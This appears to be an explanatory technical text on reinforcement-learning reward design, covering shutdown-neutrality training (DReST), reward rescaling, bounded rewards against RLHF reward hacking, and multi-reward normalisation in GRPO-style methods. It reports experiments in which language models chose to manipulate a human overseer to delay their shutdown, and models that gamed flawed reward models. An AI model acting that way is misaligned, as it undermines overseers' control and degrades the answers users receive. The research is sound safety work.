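Thornley and colleagues measure two properties of a trained policy. Usefulness is the expected share of available coins that the agent collects, given the length of each run. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it splits its choices 90–10, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

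Any policy with the highest expected return is provably maximally useful and maximally neutral, for every λ between 0 and 1 and every meta-episode of at least two runs. The factor involving λ is always positive, so collecting more of the available coins always raises the expected return. Perfect play is worth the same at each length, so neither length has a built-in advantage. The factor falls each time the agent repeats a length, so moving probability from a more common length to a less common one also raises the expected return.

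The smallest case is easy to check. Suppose there are two runs and two lengths, and the agent always collects every available coin. It chooses the long version with probability p. The first run earns 1. The second earns √λ if it has the same length as the first and 1/√λ if it has the other length. The two lengths differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected total is

1 + √λ + 2p(1 − p) × (1/√λ − √λ)

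The last bracket is positive whenever λ is between 0 and 1, and p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. Choosing each length half the time is therefore optimal for every allowed λ. The benefit over always choosing the same length varies greatly:

| λ | Always the same length | Each length half the time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.995 | 2.000 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 1.949 | 2.001 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 1.707 | 2.061 | 0.354 |

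At λ = 1 the gain would be zero and every p would be equally good. Near 1, an even split is still optimal, but its advantage may be too small for training to detect among noisy returns. A 60–40 split gets 96 per cent of the available gain at any λ, so training has only a weak signal for moving from there to an even split.

The theorem assumes that the agent does not remember earlier runs. An agent that could recognise the second run would choose one length first and the other second. It would earn 1 + 1/√λ, or 2.054 at λ = 0.9, which is more than the 2.001 from choosing at random. Each choice would then be predictable, so the agent would not be neutral in the intended sense. A language-model agent that keeps notes between runs would break this assumption.

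### How λ and the number of runs work together

A longer meta-episode strengthens the incentive to vary. With two lengths, the most extreme factors occur in the last run if all the earlier runs had the same length:

| λ | Runs per meta-episode | Factor for repeating the length | Factor for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 64 | 0.036 | 28 |
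| 0.8 | 32 | 0.031 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.00002 | 46,000 |

In the first row, the agent has little reason to vary its choice. In the last row, a single unusual run can earn thousands of times more than an ordinary one, and the resulting update may ruin the policy. The theorem applies equally to these settings because it concerns only the optimal policy.

The two settings also determine how accurately the designer must know m. If the reward omits the division by m, the two lengths can have different values. In the two-run example at λ = 0.9, the optimal agent always chooses the better length once it is worth about 11 per cent more than the other. At λ = 0.5, the agent does so only once the better length is worth 2.4 times as much as the other.

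In one experiment, agents trained with longer meta-episodes tolerated much larger errors. Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m and varied one coin's value from 0.01 to 100 while keeping the other at 1, with ten agents per value. At λ = 0.9, neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so the agents tolerated a tenfold error in either direction. But 0.5 is a lenient threshold, since an agent that chose the same length 89 per cent of the time would meet it.

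### What the sweeps found

In their main grid world, Thornley and colleagues tested λ at 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and eight meta-episode sizes from 8 to 1,024 runs, with eight agents for each of the 40 combinations. Agents had low neutrality when λ was high and meta-episodes were short. When λ was low and meta-episodes were long, training became unstable and agents were less useful. Agents did well on both measures with the values used in the main experiments, λ = 0.9 and 64 runs.

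This sensitivity sweep shows that the proof does not remove the need for tuning. Thornley and colleagues capped rewards at 5, so the reward in the sweep differed slightly from the one in the theorem. Without the cap, training was especially unstable with low λ and long meta-episodes. All agents had the same total of 131,072 runs, so the number of meta-episodes fell from 16,384 at the smallest meta-episode size to 128 at the largest. Some of the poor results at large sizes may be due to the small number of meta-episodes.

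In the later study, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used PPO to search λ from 0.5 to 0.99 and meta-episode sizes from 4 to 64. They scored agents on validation grid worlds after 20 million steps, and chose λ = 0.9 and meta-episodes of 32 runs. The purpose was to select settings, and they do not state how many seeds each combination had. The score weighted usefulness at 0.7 and neutrality at 0.3, so an agent with perfect usefulness and no neutrality would still score 0.7. The search showed the same balance between λ and meta-episode size, but it does not establish a working range.

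### Experiments with DReST

In the first study, agents learned with a simple algorithm that stores action probabilities in a table. After training with λ = 0.9 and 64 runs per meta-episode, ten DReST agents had an average neutrality of 0.99 and usefulness of 0.90 in the main grid world. Ten agents trained with an ordinary coin reward had a neutrality of 0.20 and usefulness of 0.94. The DReST agents therefore chose lengths nearly at random and were only slightly less effective at collecting coins. Each agent ran in the same grid world it had trained in, so this result does not show whether the behaviour carries over to new ones.

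Cullen and colleagues tested that with neural networks. They trained agents on 976 grid worlds and tested them on others not used in training, with λ = 0.9, 32 runs per meta-episode and five seeds.

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness in training | Usefulness in new grid worlds | Neutrality in new grid worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
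| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The difference in neutrality is far larger than the variation between seeds, which was about 0.01. It is less certain that the reward caused the gain in usefulness. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices prevented the agents from memorising the training grid worlds. But they tuned PPO more heavily with DReST, trying 48 configurations compared with 18 for the ordinary reward.

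They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written versions of the coin problem. Here they lowered λ to 0.8 to speed up training and kept 32 runs. On 1,000 new prompts, the model collected the best coin for its chosen length every time, and its neutrality was 0.97.

A further test let the model influence a human overseer to make a late shutdown more likely. In the example prompt, leaving the overseer alone gave 21 coins after an early shutdown and 46 after a late one. Influencing the overseer reduced these amounts to 8 and 30 but raised the chance of a late shutdown from 10 to 75 per cent, so the expected number of coins rose slightly, from 23.5 to 24.5. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer in 91 per cent of 100 prompts, and the DReST model in 47 per cent.

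That is a large reduction, but a rate of 47 per cent is close to what a model would get by picking answers at random, and it falls well short of the behaviour the theory is meant to produce. Thornley and colleagues argue that, under further conditions on how an agent handles uncertainty, a neutral agent will never give up coins to change when it shuts down. Such an agent would always leave the overseer alone, because influencing the overseer means fewer coins at both lengths. The theorem about λ does not cover this step from neutrality to accepting shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes neutrality more narrowly, as removing one source of resistance, a preference for longer histories.

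### Putting one objective strictly first

Some designers want one objective to take priority over another whatever the amounts involved. A weighted sum with fixed weights may not preserve that priority. Suppose a delivery robot can't climb kerbs, so it should avoid them even if that means crossing a lawn, but should otherwise stay off lawns. If the penalty is 50 for a kerb and 1 for each metre of lawn, the robot will cross 30 metres of lawn to avoid a kerb, as intended. On a longer trip, however, it will choose the kerb to avoid 80 metres of lawn. The priority holds on every trip only if the kerb penalty exceeds the largest total lawn penalty that any trip can involve.

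A lexicographic ordering compares options on the most important cost first and uses the next cost only to choose among those that remain. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) applies this to robots that already have a trained policy. The policy proposes several movements, and the method adjusts each one before the robot acts, without changing the policy's weights.

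Let g be the higher-priority cost, such as crossing a kerb, and f the lower-priority cost, such as driving on grass. ∇g and ∇f are their gradients, which show how each cost changes as the movement changes. The method moves against the direction

∇f + w·∇g

where

w = max(0, (φ − ∇f·∇g) / |∇g|²)

and φ is the smaller of α·g and β·|∇g|². The designer chooses α and β, both positive, and the method recalculates w at every adjustment. If reducing f already reduces g fast enough, w is zero. Otherwise, w is just large enough to make g fall at the required rate.

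For example, suppose g = 0.2, |∇g| = 1, ∇f·∇g = −0.5, and α = β = 1. The negative product means that reducing the grass cost would raise the kerb cost. Then φ = 0.2 and w = 0.7. If someone measures grass in units ten times smaller, the product becomes −5 and w rises to 5.2. To keep the kerb cost from rising, a fixed weight would have to exceed 0.5 in the first case and 5 in the second.

α should therefore be easier to set than an ordinary weight, because it controls how fast g falls and not which cost comes first. A very small α could still cause trouble, because the method would stop g from rising but do little to remove an existing violation. In a controlled study of robot manipulation, Jia and How found that their method matched the best results of a fixed weight over a substantially wider range of settings. The fixed weight's effective range also moved when they changed the steering strength.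 On LIBERO, another set of manipulation tasks, the costs had similar scales across episodes, and a well-tuned fixed weight did equally well. The method therefore helps most when the sizes of the costs vary or the designer cannot tune a weight for each situation.

The guarantee holds only to first order, meaning for sufficiently small adjustments. It also requires costs with usable gradients. Where ∇g is zero, the gradient doesn't show how to reduce g, so the method reduces only f. A movement with zero predicted kerb cost is safe only if the robot moves as predicted.

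A strict ordering can also produce an agent that does nothing. In the route example, an agent that puts avoiding falls first never sets out. Allowing a fall rate up to 2 percentage points above the lowest available avoids this, and is equivalent to the 2 per cent cost budget used earlier. Jia and How use tolerances, each in the units of its own cost, to choose among the adjusted movements. Their procedure can also discard movements that leave the robot standing still before it compares the rest.

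## Rescaling, bounding and combining rewards

Measuring grass in smaller units changed the weight that Jia and How's method needed, although the robot's task stayed the same. Units also matter in ordinary training, where multiplying every reward by ten may make the agent learn faster, more slowly or not at all. Many algorithms therefore transform rewards before learning from them. Some of these transformations affect only training, while others also change which policy is best.

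### Where reward scale enters training

The policy gradient is proportional to the advantage, so multiplying all rewards by ten makes the gradient ten times larger. Optimisers such as Adam cancel most of this effect because they divide each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size.

Scale matters more for the critic, which learns to predict returns by reducing its squared error. If rewards grow tenfold, the squared error grows a hundredfold, and if the critic shares a network with the policy, its loss can dominate the updates to the shared layers. A new critic's predictions start near zero, so it needs far more updates to reach returns of 1,000 than returns of 10. Scale also sets the balance between the reward and any entropy or KL term, as in the route example, where an engineer divided the rewards by 100.

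### Dividing by a running standard deviation

A common remedy has three steps:

1. Keep a running discounted total of the rewards, where the new total is γ times the old one plus the latest reward.
2. Estimate the standard deviation of this total, σ, over all experience so far.
3. Divide each reward by σ before the agent learns from it.

If all rewards grow tenfold, σ does too, so the agent learns from the same numbers as before. The method removes the rewards' absolute scale but keeps their proportions.

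But σ also depends on the reward hyperparameters. In the route example, returns on the safe route have a standard deviation of 3.5 at a fall penalty of 25 and 40.8 at a penalty of 400. After dividing by σ, the penalty rises only from 7.1 to 9.8, while the goal reward, originally 10 in both cases, falls from 2.9 to 0.25. Raising the penalty sixteenfold therefore mainly shrinks the scaled goal reward. If the algorithm has an entropy bonus with a fixed weight, the heavier penalty also makes the agent's choices more random.

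Some algorithms rescale the advantages instead, which in the PPO experiments by Adkins and colleagues raised sensitivity along with the tuned score.

### Adaptive targets with PopArt

PopArt leaves the rewards alone and rescales only what the critic has to predict. The critic's network outputs a normalised number n, and the predicted return is σ·n + μ, where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the critic's targets. Each update works as follows:

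1. Use the new targets to update μ and σ.
2. Adjust the weights and offset of the network's last layer so that every predicted return stays the same.
3. Train the network on the normalised target, (target − μ)/σ.

For example, suppose μ = 0, σ = 10 and n = 0.5, so the predicted return is 5. Larger returns then arrive and move μ to 20 and σ to 50. Without the second step, the prediction would jump to 45. The adjustment changes n to −0.3, so the prediction stays at 50 × (−0.3) + 20 = 5.

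PopArt discards the absolute size of the critic's errors. An error of 5 when returns vary by 50 counts the same as an error of 0.5 when they vary by 5. PopArt doesn't change the rewards, so the optimal policy stays the same. But it can't reduce the noise in returns. With a fall penalty of 400, the safe route is worth 0.9 more than refusing, which is only about 0.02 standard deviations.

### Compressing large values with symlog

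The symlog transform shrinks large numbers of either sign:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

Symlog turns 0.5 into 0.41, 10 into 2.4, 100 into 4.6, 1,000 into 6.9 and −1,000 into −6.9. It needs no running statistics, so it adds no settings. DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, uses symlog for its predictions of rewards and returns, and converts them back before using them.

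The transform loses no information about a single number, but it distorts averages. At a fall penalty of 400, the risky route returns 8 on nine trips out of ten and −402 on the tenth, for an average of −33. If a critic averages the transformed returns and then converts the result back, it gets about 3, so it would rate the risky route above refusing, which returns 0. The algorithm can avoid this by predicting the probability of each level of return and converting the levels back before averaging.

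Applying symlog to the rewards themselves changes the task. In the route example, the step cost of 0.5 hardly shrinks, while the goal reward and the fall penalty shrink a great deal. After the transformation, the safe route has a negative return at every fall penalty, and the risky route is optimal for penalties up to about 8,100. A penalty of 100, which made the agent take the safe route under the original reward, now leaves it on the risky one.

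### Subtracting the average reward

Suppose a robot runs indefinitely and receives a reward of about 10 per step. With γ = 0.99, every state has a value near 1,000, even if the values of the best and worst states differ by only 5. The critic has to learn this large common value before it can distinguish the states. With γ = 0.999, the common value is about 10,000.

Reward centring subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward. This removes the value that all states share, so the critic learns only how much better or worse than average each state is. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

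In an episodic task, the same subtraction acts as a step penalty and favours short episodes. At a fall penalty of 50, the safe route returns 4.4 over ten steps, an average of 0.44 per step, and the risky route returns 2 over four steps. Subtracting 0.44 from the reward at every step lowers the safe route's return to 0 and the risky route's to 0.24, so the risky route becomes the better choice.

| Method | What it discards | Can it change the best policy? |
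|---|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by σ | Absolute scale | Only with an entropy or KL term, if σ is steady |
| PopArt | Absolute size of the critic's errors | No |
| Symlog on predictions | Weight of extreme returns, if averaged before converting back | No, if the averages are right |
| Symlog on rewards | Proportions between rewards | Yes |
| Reward centring | Overall level of reward | Only if episodes can end |

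### Bounded rewards: Preference as Reward

When developers train a language model on human preferences, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. Very high scores often reflect flaws in the reward model, so a language model that chases them may get worse. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a bounded reward called Preference as Reward, or PAR:

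reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

Here r is the answer's score and r_ref is the score of the reference (starting) model's answer to the same prompt. The function is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Developers usually fit reward models so that the same formula gives the probability that people prefer one answer to another. The PAR reward is therefore the estimated probability that people prefer the new answer to the reference answer.

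At the start of training, the two scores are about equal, the reward is near 0.5, and the curve is steepest. A lead of 2 points gives a reward of 0.88, a lead of 5 gives 0.993, and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995. The model therefore learns quickly at first and gains almost nothing from extreme scores later.

Fu and colleagues give two reasons for this shape. First, large rewards make the critic's targets highly variable, and the critic's errors then cause overly aggressive policy updates. Second, high scores are less reliable. In their experiments, the reward model's preference for an answer tracked an outside judge's verdict up to about 0.8, but did so less reliably above that.

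The curve also changes how strongly the KL penalty restrains the policy. With their KL weight of 0.005, raising the raw reward from 5 to 10 would offset the penalty for a KL divergence of 1,000. Under PAR, the same increase is worth 0.0067 and offsets the penalty for a divergence of about 1.3. They also prove that the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², but this adds little, since the limit is a million at their γ of 0.999.

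Their main experiment used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on about 33,000 examples. They compared PAR with the raw score and seven other methods. A separate language model judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the starting model, with a correction for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardised with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
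| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% |
| Log of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score from a reward model with averaged weights | 60.7% |
| Rescaled with a running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Two other methods that changed the reward model scored 0 per cent. Standardising the score failed completely because it changes the units without removing the incentive to chase extreme scores. Clipping limits the reward at any given moment, but it also failed. One likely cause is that the limits follow the running mean, so they rise with the model's scores. Minimum–maximum rescaling came within 4 points of PAR, which suggests that bounding the reward matters more than the exact curve.

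In robustness tests, using one reference answer per prompt worked about as well as using ten, but leaving out the reference score made the results much worse. A second pass through the data lowered the win rates of the two closest competitors but hardly affected PAR. When the sigmoid rose slowly at first and then abruptly, the model learned more slowly and later began reward hacking.

None of these tests measures how PAR depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. If the scores grew tenfold, a lead of 0.5 would become a lead of 5 and earn a reward of 0.993, so the reward would change noticeably over a much narrower range of leads. Fu and colleagues say that how quickly the reward should level off is still an open question.

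They repeated the comparison on larger models with a different set of conversations. With PPO and the raw score, training collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while PAR remained stable on both. On Qwen3-4B, training didn't collapse with either reward, and PAR brought little benefit. These results support PAR beyond the first model, but they come from the same team, and the largest model has 9 billion parameters. PAR also did little to improve the best checkpoint. It mainly keeps the model good for longer during training, which widens the range of training times that work.

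PAR has a drawback for safety, because the sigmoid also flattens at the bottom. An answer 10 points worse than the reference gets a reward only 0.0067 lower than an answer 5 points worse. Suppose a model scores 1 point above the reference on 99 per cent of prompts and 200 points below it on the rest. Its average raw score is about 1 point below the reference, but its average PAR reward is 0.72, well above the 0.5 it would get for matching the reference. Designers who use a bounded reward therefore need a separate way to handle rare, severe failures.

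### What GRPO's normalisation removes

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so if there is only one reward function, multiplying it by ten or adding 5 to it leaves the advantages unchanged. The division can also undo the saturation in PAR. If four answers lead the reference by 5, 6, 7 and 8 points, their PAR rewards differ by less than 0.007, but after GRPO's division the advantages run from −1.6 to 0.9, about as far apart as they would be with the raw scores. This may partly explain why PAR had a smaller effect with GRPO. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate ended at about 0.62 with PAR and 0.52 with the raw score, and on Qwen3-4B the raw score did slightly better. Fu and colleagues explain the smaller effect differently, saying that PAR helps to stabilise the critic, which GRPO doesn't have.

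GRPO's normalisation does not remove the weights between rewards. Suppose the reward is correctness + w × safety, with each part scored 0 or 1:

| Answer | Advantage at w = 0.1 | At w = 1 | At w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and safe | 1.09 | 1.41 | 1.09 |
| Correct but unsafe | 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong but safe | −0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Wrong and unsafe | −1.09 | −1.41 | −1.09 |

The safety weight w determines whether the model learns to give correct but unsafe answers, but in some groups it has no effect. If all four answers in a group are correct, only safety varies and the division cancels w, so a weight of 0.001 gives the same advantages as a weight of 100. The weight matters only in groups where both rewards vary, so its influence changes as the model improves.

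### GDPO: normalising each reward separately

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also give an answer that earns two rewards the same advantage as an answer that earns one. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with groups of two answers and two rewards, each scored 0 or 1. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.414, so the advantages are the same.

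GDPO normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the sums over the whole batch. If a group's total rewards are 0 and 1, only one reward varies, and the normalised rewards still sum to −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, each reward contributes −0.707 and 0.707, so the sums are −1.414 and 1.414. The final rescaling keeps this difference between the groups.

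When three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites. With equal weights they add up to zero, the same result as under GRPO, although Liu and colleagues claim an advantage in this case too.

Their first experiment trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for following the required format. Over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy and 80.7 per cent format compliance, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent for GRPO. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO would also separate totals of 1 and 2, but the model trained that way never learned the format.

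In mathematics, models were rewarded for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and test, and higher accuracy in 10. The largest accuracy gain was on AIME, a difficult competition, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4 per cent with GDPO and 23.1 per cent with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8 per cent before training, so GDPO mainly avoided an accuracy loss that GRPO caused. The share of its answers over the limit fell from 91.5 per cent before training to 6.5 per cent with GDPO.

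Later comparisons mostly favour GDPO. In *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) repeated the tool-calling task and found higher accuracy and format compliance with GDPO on both model sizes. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe images, using continuous rewards for accuracy, coverage and language, and report that GDPO improves on GRPO there too. They point out that GRPO cannot distinguish two captions whose rewards have the same weighted sum.

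That is a defect only if the designer didn't mean the weights to express a trade-off. If one point of coverage is worth one point of accuracy, captions with equal sums should count equally. GDPO divides each weight by the spread of its reward within the group, so the exchange rate between rewards varies from group to group instead of staying fixed. In a group of 16 answers, a single unsafe answer gets a safety advantage of −3.75, but if 8 are unsafe, each gets −0.97. A switching value calculated from the raw rewards therefore no longer applies.

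*MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed reweighting rewards by their variance. It claims that this removes the need to tune reward scales by hand. That is plausible for differences in units, but the designer still has to decide how much each goal matters.

### When changing a weight has little effect

Liu and colleagues tested whether a lower length weight would make a 7-billion-parameter model prioritize correctness. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points with either algorithm, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. This insensitivity is unwelcome because the weight is meant to change the balance between the goals.

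They then gave the length reward only to answers that were also correct. The table shows the AIME results at equal weights.

| Length reward | Algorithm | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short, correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For short, correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

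With this conditioned reward, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as a designer would expect. A calculation with raw rewards suggests why the weight had so little effect in the original reward. Suppose a short answer has a 10 per cent chance of being correct and a long answer 30 per cent. If every short answer earns the length reward w, the long answer is better only when w is below 0.2, and all four weights tested are higher. If only correct short answers earn it, the short answer is worth 0.1 × (1 + w), so the long answer is better for any w below 2.

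Conditioning also means that, for any positive w, a short correct answer scores higher than a long correct one, which scores higher than any wrong answer. The value of w then affects only how much accuracy can be lost in exchange for a shorter answer.

### SAW: weights that change during training

Models often learn one reward well before another. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that the correctness reward for tool calls levelled off after 25 to 30 training steps, while the format reward was only beginning to rise. SAW recalculates the weights for every batch, setting each reward's weight to its coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) as a share of the sum across all rewards.

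For example, suppose the correctness reward has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the format reward has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Their coefficients of variation are 0.053 and 2, so format gets 97 per cent of the weight. SAW can apply these weights to the raw rewards in GRPO or to the separately normalised advantages in GDPO.

| Model and task | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
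|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, tool calls | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| 3 billion parameters, tool calls | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, summaries (out of 20) | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 19.07 |

SAW improved every score and added less than 3 per cent to training time, but some of the gains were tiny. He and colleagues averaged four evaluations, which doesn't measure variation between training runs. GDPO alone is not always better than GRPO, since it did worse on the 3-billion-parameter model.

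SAW's weights also depend on where a reward's scale starts. Adding a positive constant to every reward raises the mean without changing the standard deviation, so the coefficient falls. Scoring summaries from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10 would therefore change the weights unless the designer subtracts the minimum first.

### Does separate normalisation magnify rewards that rarely vary?

Dividing by a small standard deviation can turn noise into a strong signal. He and colleagues give an example with four answers. One reward is nearly perfect, but noise raises it by 0.05 in one answer and lowers it by 0.05 in another. Normalising each reward separately turns these fluctuations into advantages of 1.41 and −1.41. A real improvement in the other reward gives one answer an advantage of 1.73. If that answer also has the downward fluctuation, its total is 0.32, and it ranks below the answer with the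 upward fluctuation, which gets 0.84. GRPO has a related problem when only one reward varies. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates. The bound grows 25-fold if the variance of a prompt's rewards drops from 0.25 to 0.01 and nothing else changes.

Across a whole batch, however, a reward that rarely varies may have too little influence. Zheng and colleagues measure each reward's influence by summing the squares of its advantages. Under GDPO, every group in which the reward varies adds the same amount to this sum, and every other group adds nothing. If format varies in 5 per cent of groups and correctness in 60 per cent, correctness has 12 times the influence by this measure, even though both have the same weight.

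The objection is therefore strongest for continuous rewards, such as a judge's score, because they can vary slightly in every group. A reward of 0 or 1 contributes nothing when all the answers in a group pass, and when one fails, the difference is real unless the checker made a mistake.

The number of answers per group is a learning hyperparameter, but it also changes how much influence a safety reward has. If 1 per cent of answers are unsafe, about 4 per cent of groups of four contain both safe and unsafe answers, compared with 28 per cent of groups of 32. A designer should therefore hold group size fixed when sweeping reward weights.

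Zheng and colleagues propose correcting the imbalance with DARA, which gives more weight, up to a cap, to rewards that rarely vary. On the tool-calling task, the typical format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps with DARA, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. Final accuracy was similar to GDPO's, so the main benefit over GDPO was faster learning.

In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite approach and reduce a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. Their method achieved higher mathematical accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run per setting. But they note that the method has no mechanism to protect a goal the model has already met.

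These choices matter for a safety reward. Suppose 99 per cent of answers are safe, half are correct, and each group has four answers. The formulas give the following weights to the normalised safety reward, relative to correctness:

| Method | Relative weight of safety |
|---|---|
| GDPO | 1 |
| SAW with GDPO | 0.10 |
| Wang and colleagues' method, with an exponent of 1 | 0.02 |
| DARA, before its cap | 4.7 |

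The weights differ by a factor of more than 200, and none of them depends on how harmful an unsafe answer is. DARA's main version also applies the extra weight only to positive advantages, so it encourages safe answers more without punishing unsafe ones harder. A designer can multiply any of these weights by a fixed priority, as He and colleagues suggest for SAW, but then has to tune that priority.

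Even a well-chosen weight doesn't make safety a constraint. *RVPO* (2026) points out that when an algorithm averages normalised rewards, a high score on one can offset a failure on another. An unsafe answer can therefore still have a positive advantage if it is unusually helpful. If the designer has a maximum acceptable rate of unsafe answers, a cost budget expresses it more directly than any of these weights.

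## Tuning the reward and the learning algorithm together

The reward values that work depend on the learning algorithm's settings, so the common practice of settling one before tuning the other can fail. In the route example, lowering γ from 1 to 0.9 makes a fall penalty of 50 too small. A change in settings can also make a reward stop working without changing the optimal policy. For example, a penalty of 200 makes returns noisy, so it may work when each update uses 1,000 trips but fail when each uses 50.

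### Rewards that overfit

Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit to a learning setup (an algorithm, its settings and an environment) if another reward function does worse in that setup but better across a wider set of setups. They looked for overfitting in the food-and-water grid, where a reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They allowed nine values for each number and dropped the reward functions that plainly reward staying at the water, which left 5,196.

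For each reward function and setting, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that stores its estimated action values in a table. They ranked the reward functions by how many time steps the agents spent not hungry during training. In a smaller experiment, they compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions written by people. The table shows some of the results.

| Setups compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked the same way |
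|---|---|---|---|
| γ of 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ of 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column converts the correlation into the share of pairs that both setups rank in the same order, ignoring ties. If one of two reward functions is better at γ = 0.99, there is only a 54 per cent chance that it is also better at γ = 0.8.

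These correlations probably overstate the problem. Each score is an average of only ten runs, so reward functions that perform about equally well can swap ranks by chance. The evidence is stronger for individual reward functions, because Booth and colleagues retrained the most extreme cases 1,000 times. One of these functions gives a reward of 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with it averaged between about 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8.

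The size of the values the agent has to learn may explain this difference. An endless series of −1 rewards is worth −100 at γ = 0.99 but only −5 at γ = 0.8. If the table starts at zero, each action looks worse once the agent has tried it, so the agent keeps switching to others until all the estimates have fallen far enough. That takes much longer when they have to fall to −100 than when they have to fall to −5.

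Overfitting can also distort ablations, because a reward tuned for the complete algorithm may not suit the version with a component removed. Tuning the reward separately for each version makes the comparison fairer.

### What experts did in an hour

In the user study by Booth and colleagues, the 30 participants, mostly graduate students, had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. They tried about four reward functions each. Every algorithm available to them could learn from the task metric itself, but 97 per cent of them added other terms to the reward.

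Twenty-two participants tried more than one reward function and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 (68 per cent) had overfit their reward. One of them tried a reward function with values between −0.1 and 1, then submitted one with values between −5 and 100. With DDQN, the discarded function scored 138,092 and the submitted one 1,031. The larger scale may have made learning harder.

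The 68 per cent figure depends on a strict test. Booth and colleagues replaced each participant's algorithm and settings with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a reward as overfit if one of the participant's earlier attempts beat it by a set margin on any of the three. A reward could therefore count as overfit even if it worked well in the participant's own setup. The result shows that hand-tuned rewards often don't transfer, but it doesn't show that participants chose badly for their own algorithms.

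A different problem, which no change of algorithm can fix, is that 16 participants (53 per cent) wrote rewards with the wrong optimal policy in at least one layout. Most participants (83 per cent) had ranked the states from worst to best and given each a number, without considering how rewards add up. An agent can then stay at the water to keep collecting a small reward for being hungry but not thirsty.

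### How the two kinds of hyperparameter interact

Dierkes and colleagues mapped how reward weights and learning hyperparameters interact when PPO is trained on LunarLander, a simulated landing task. They paired each of three weights (for distance from the landing pad, speed and tilt) with each of three hyperparameters (the discount factor, the learning rate and a setting that mixes short-term and long-term estimates of the return). They tested 100 values of each hyperparameter, with ten seeds, and measured how long the lander took to land.

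The best distance weight changed a lot with the learning hyperparameters. The best speed weight changed less, and the best tilt weight stayed near zero. Some working ranges ended abruptly. For the distance weight, the region of successful settings was not convex, so a setting halfway between two that work may fail. Some reward weights did badly at every value of the learning hyperparameter, so tuning the algorithm could not have made them work.

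### Searching for both at once

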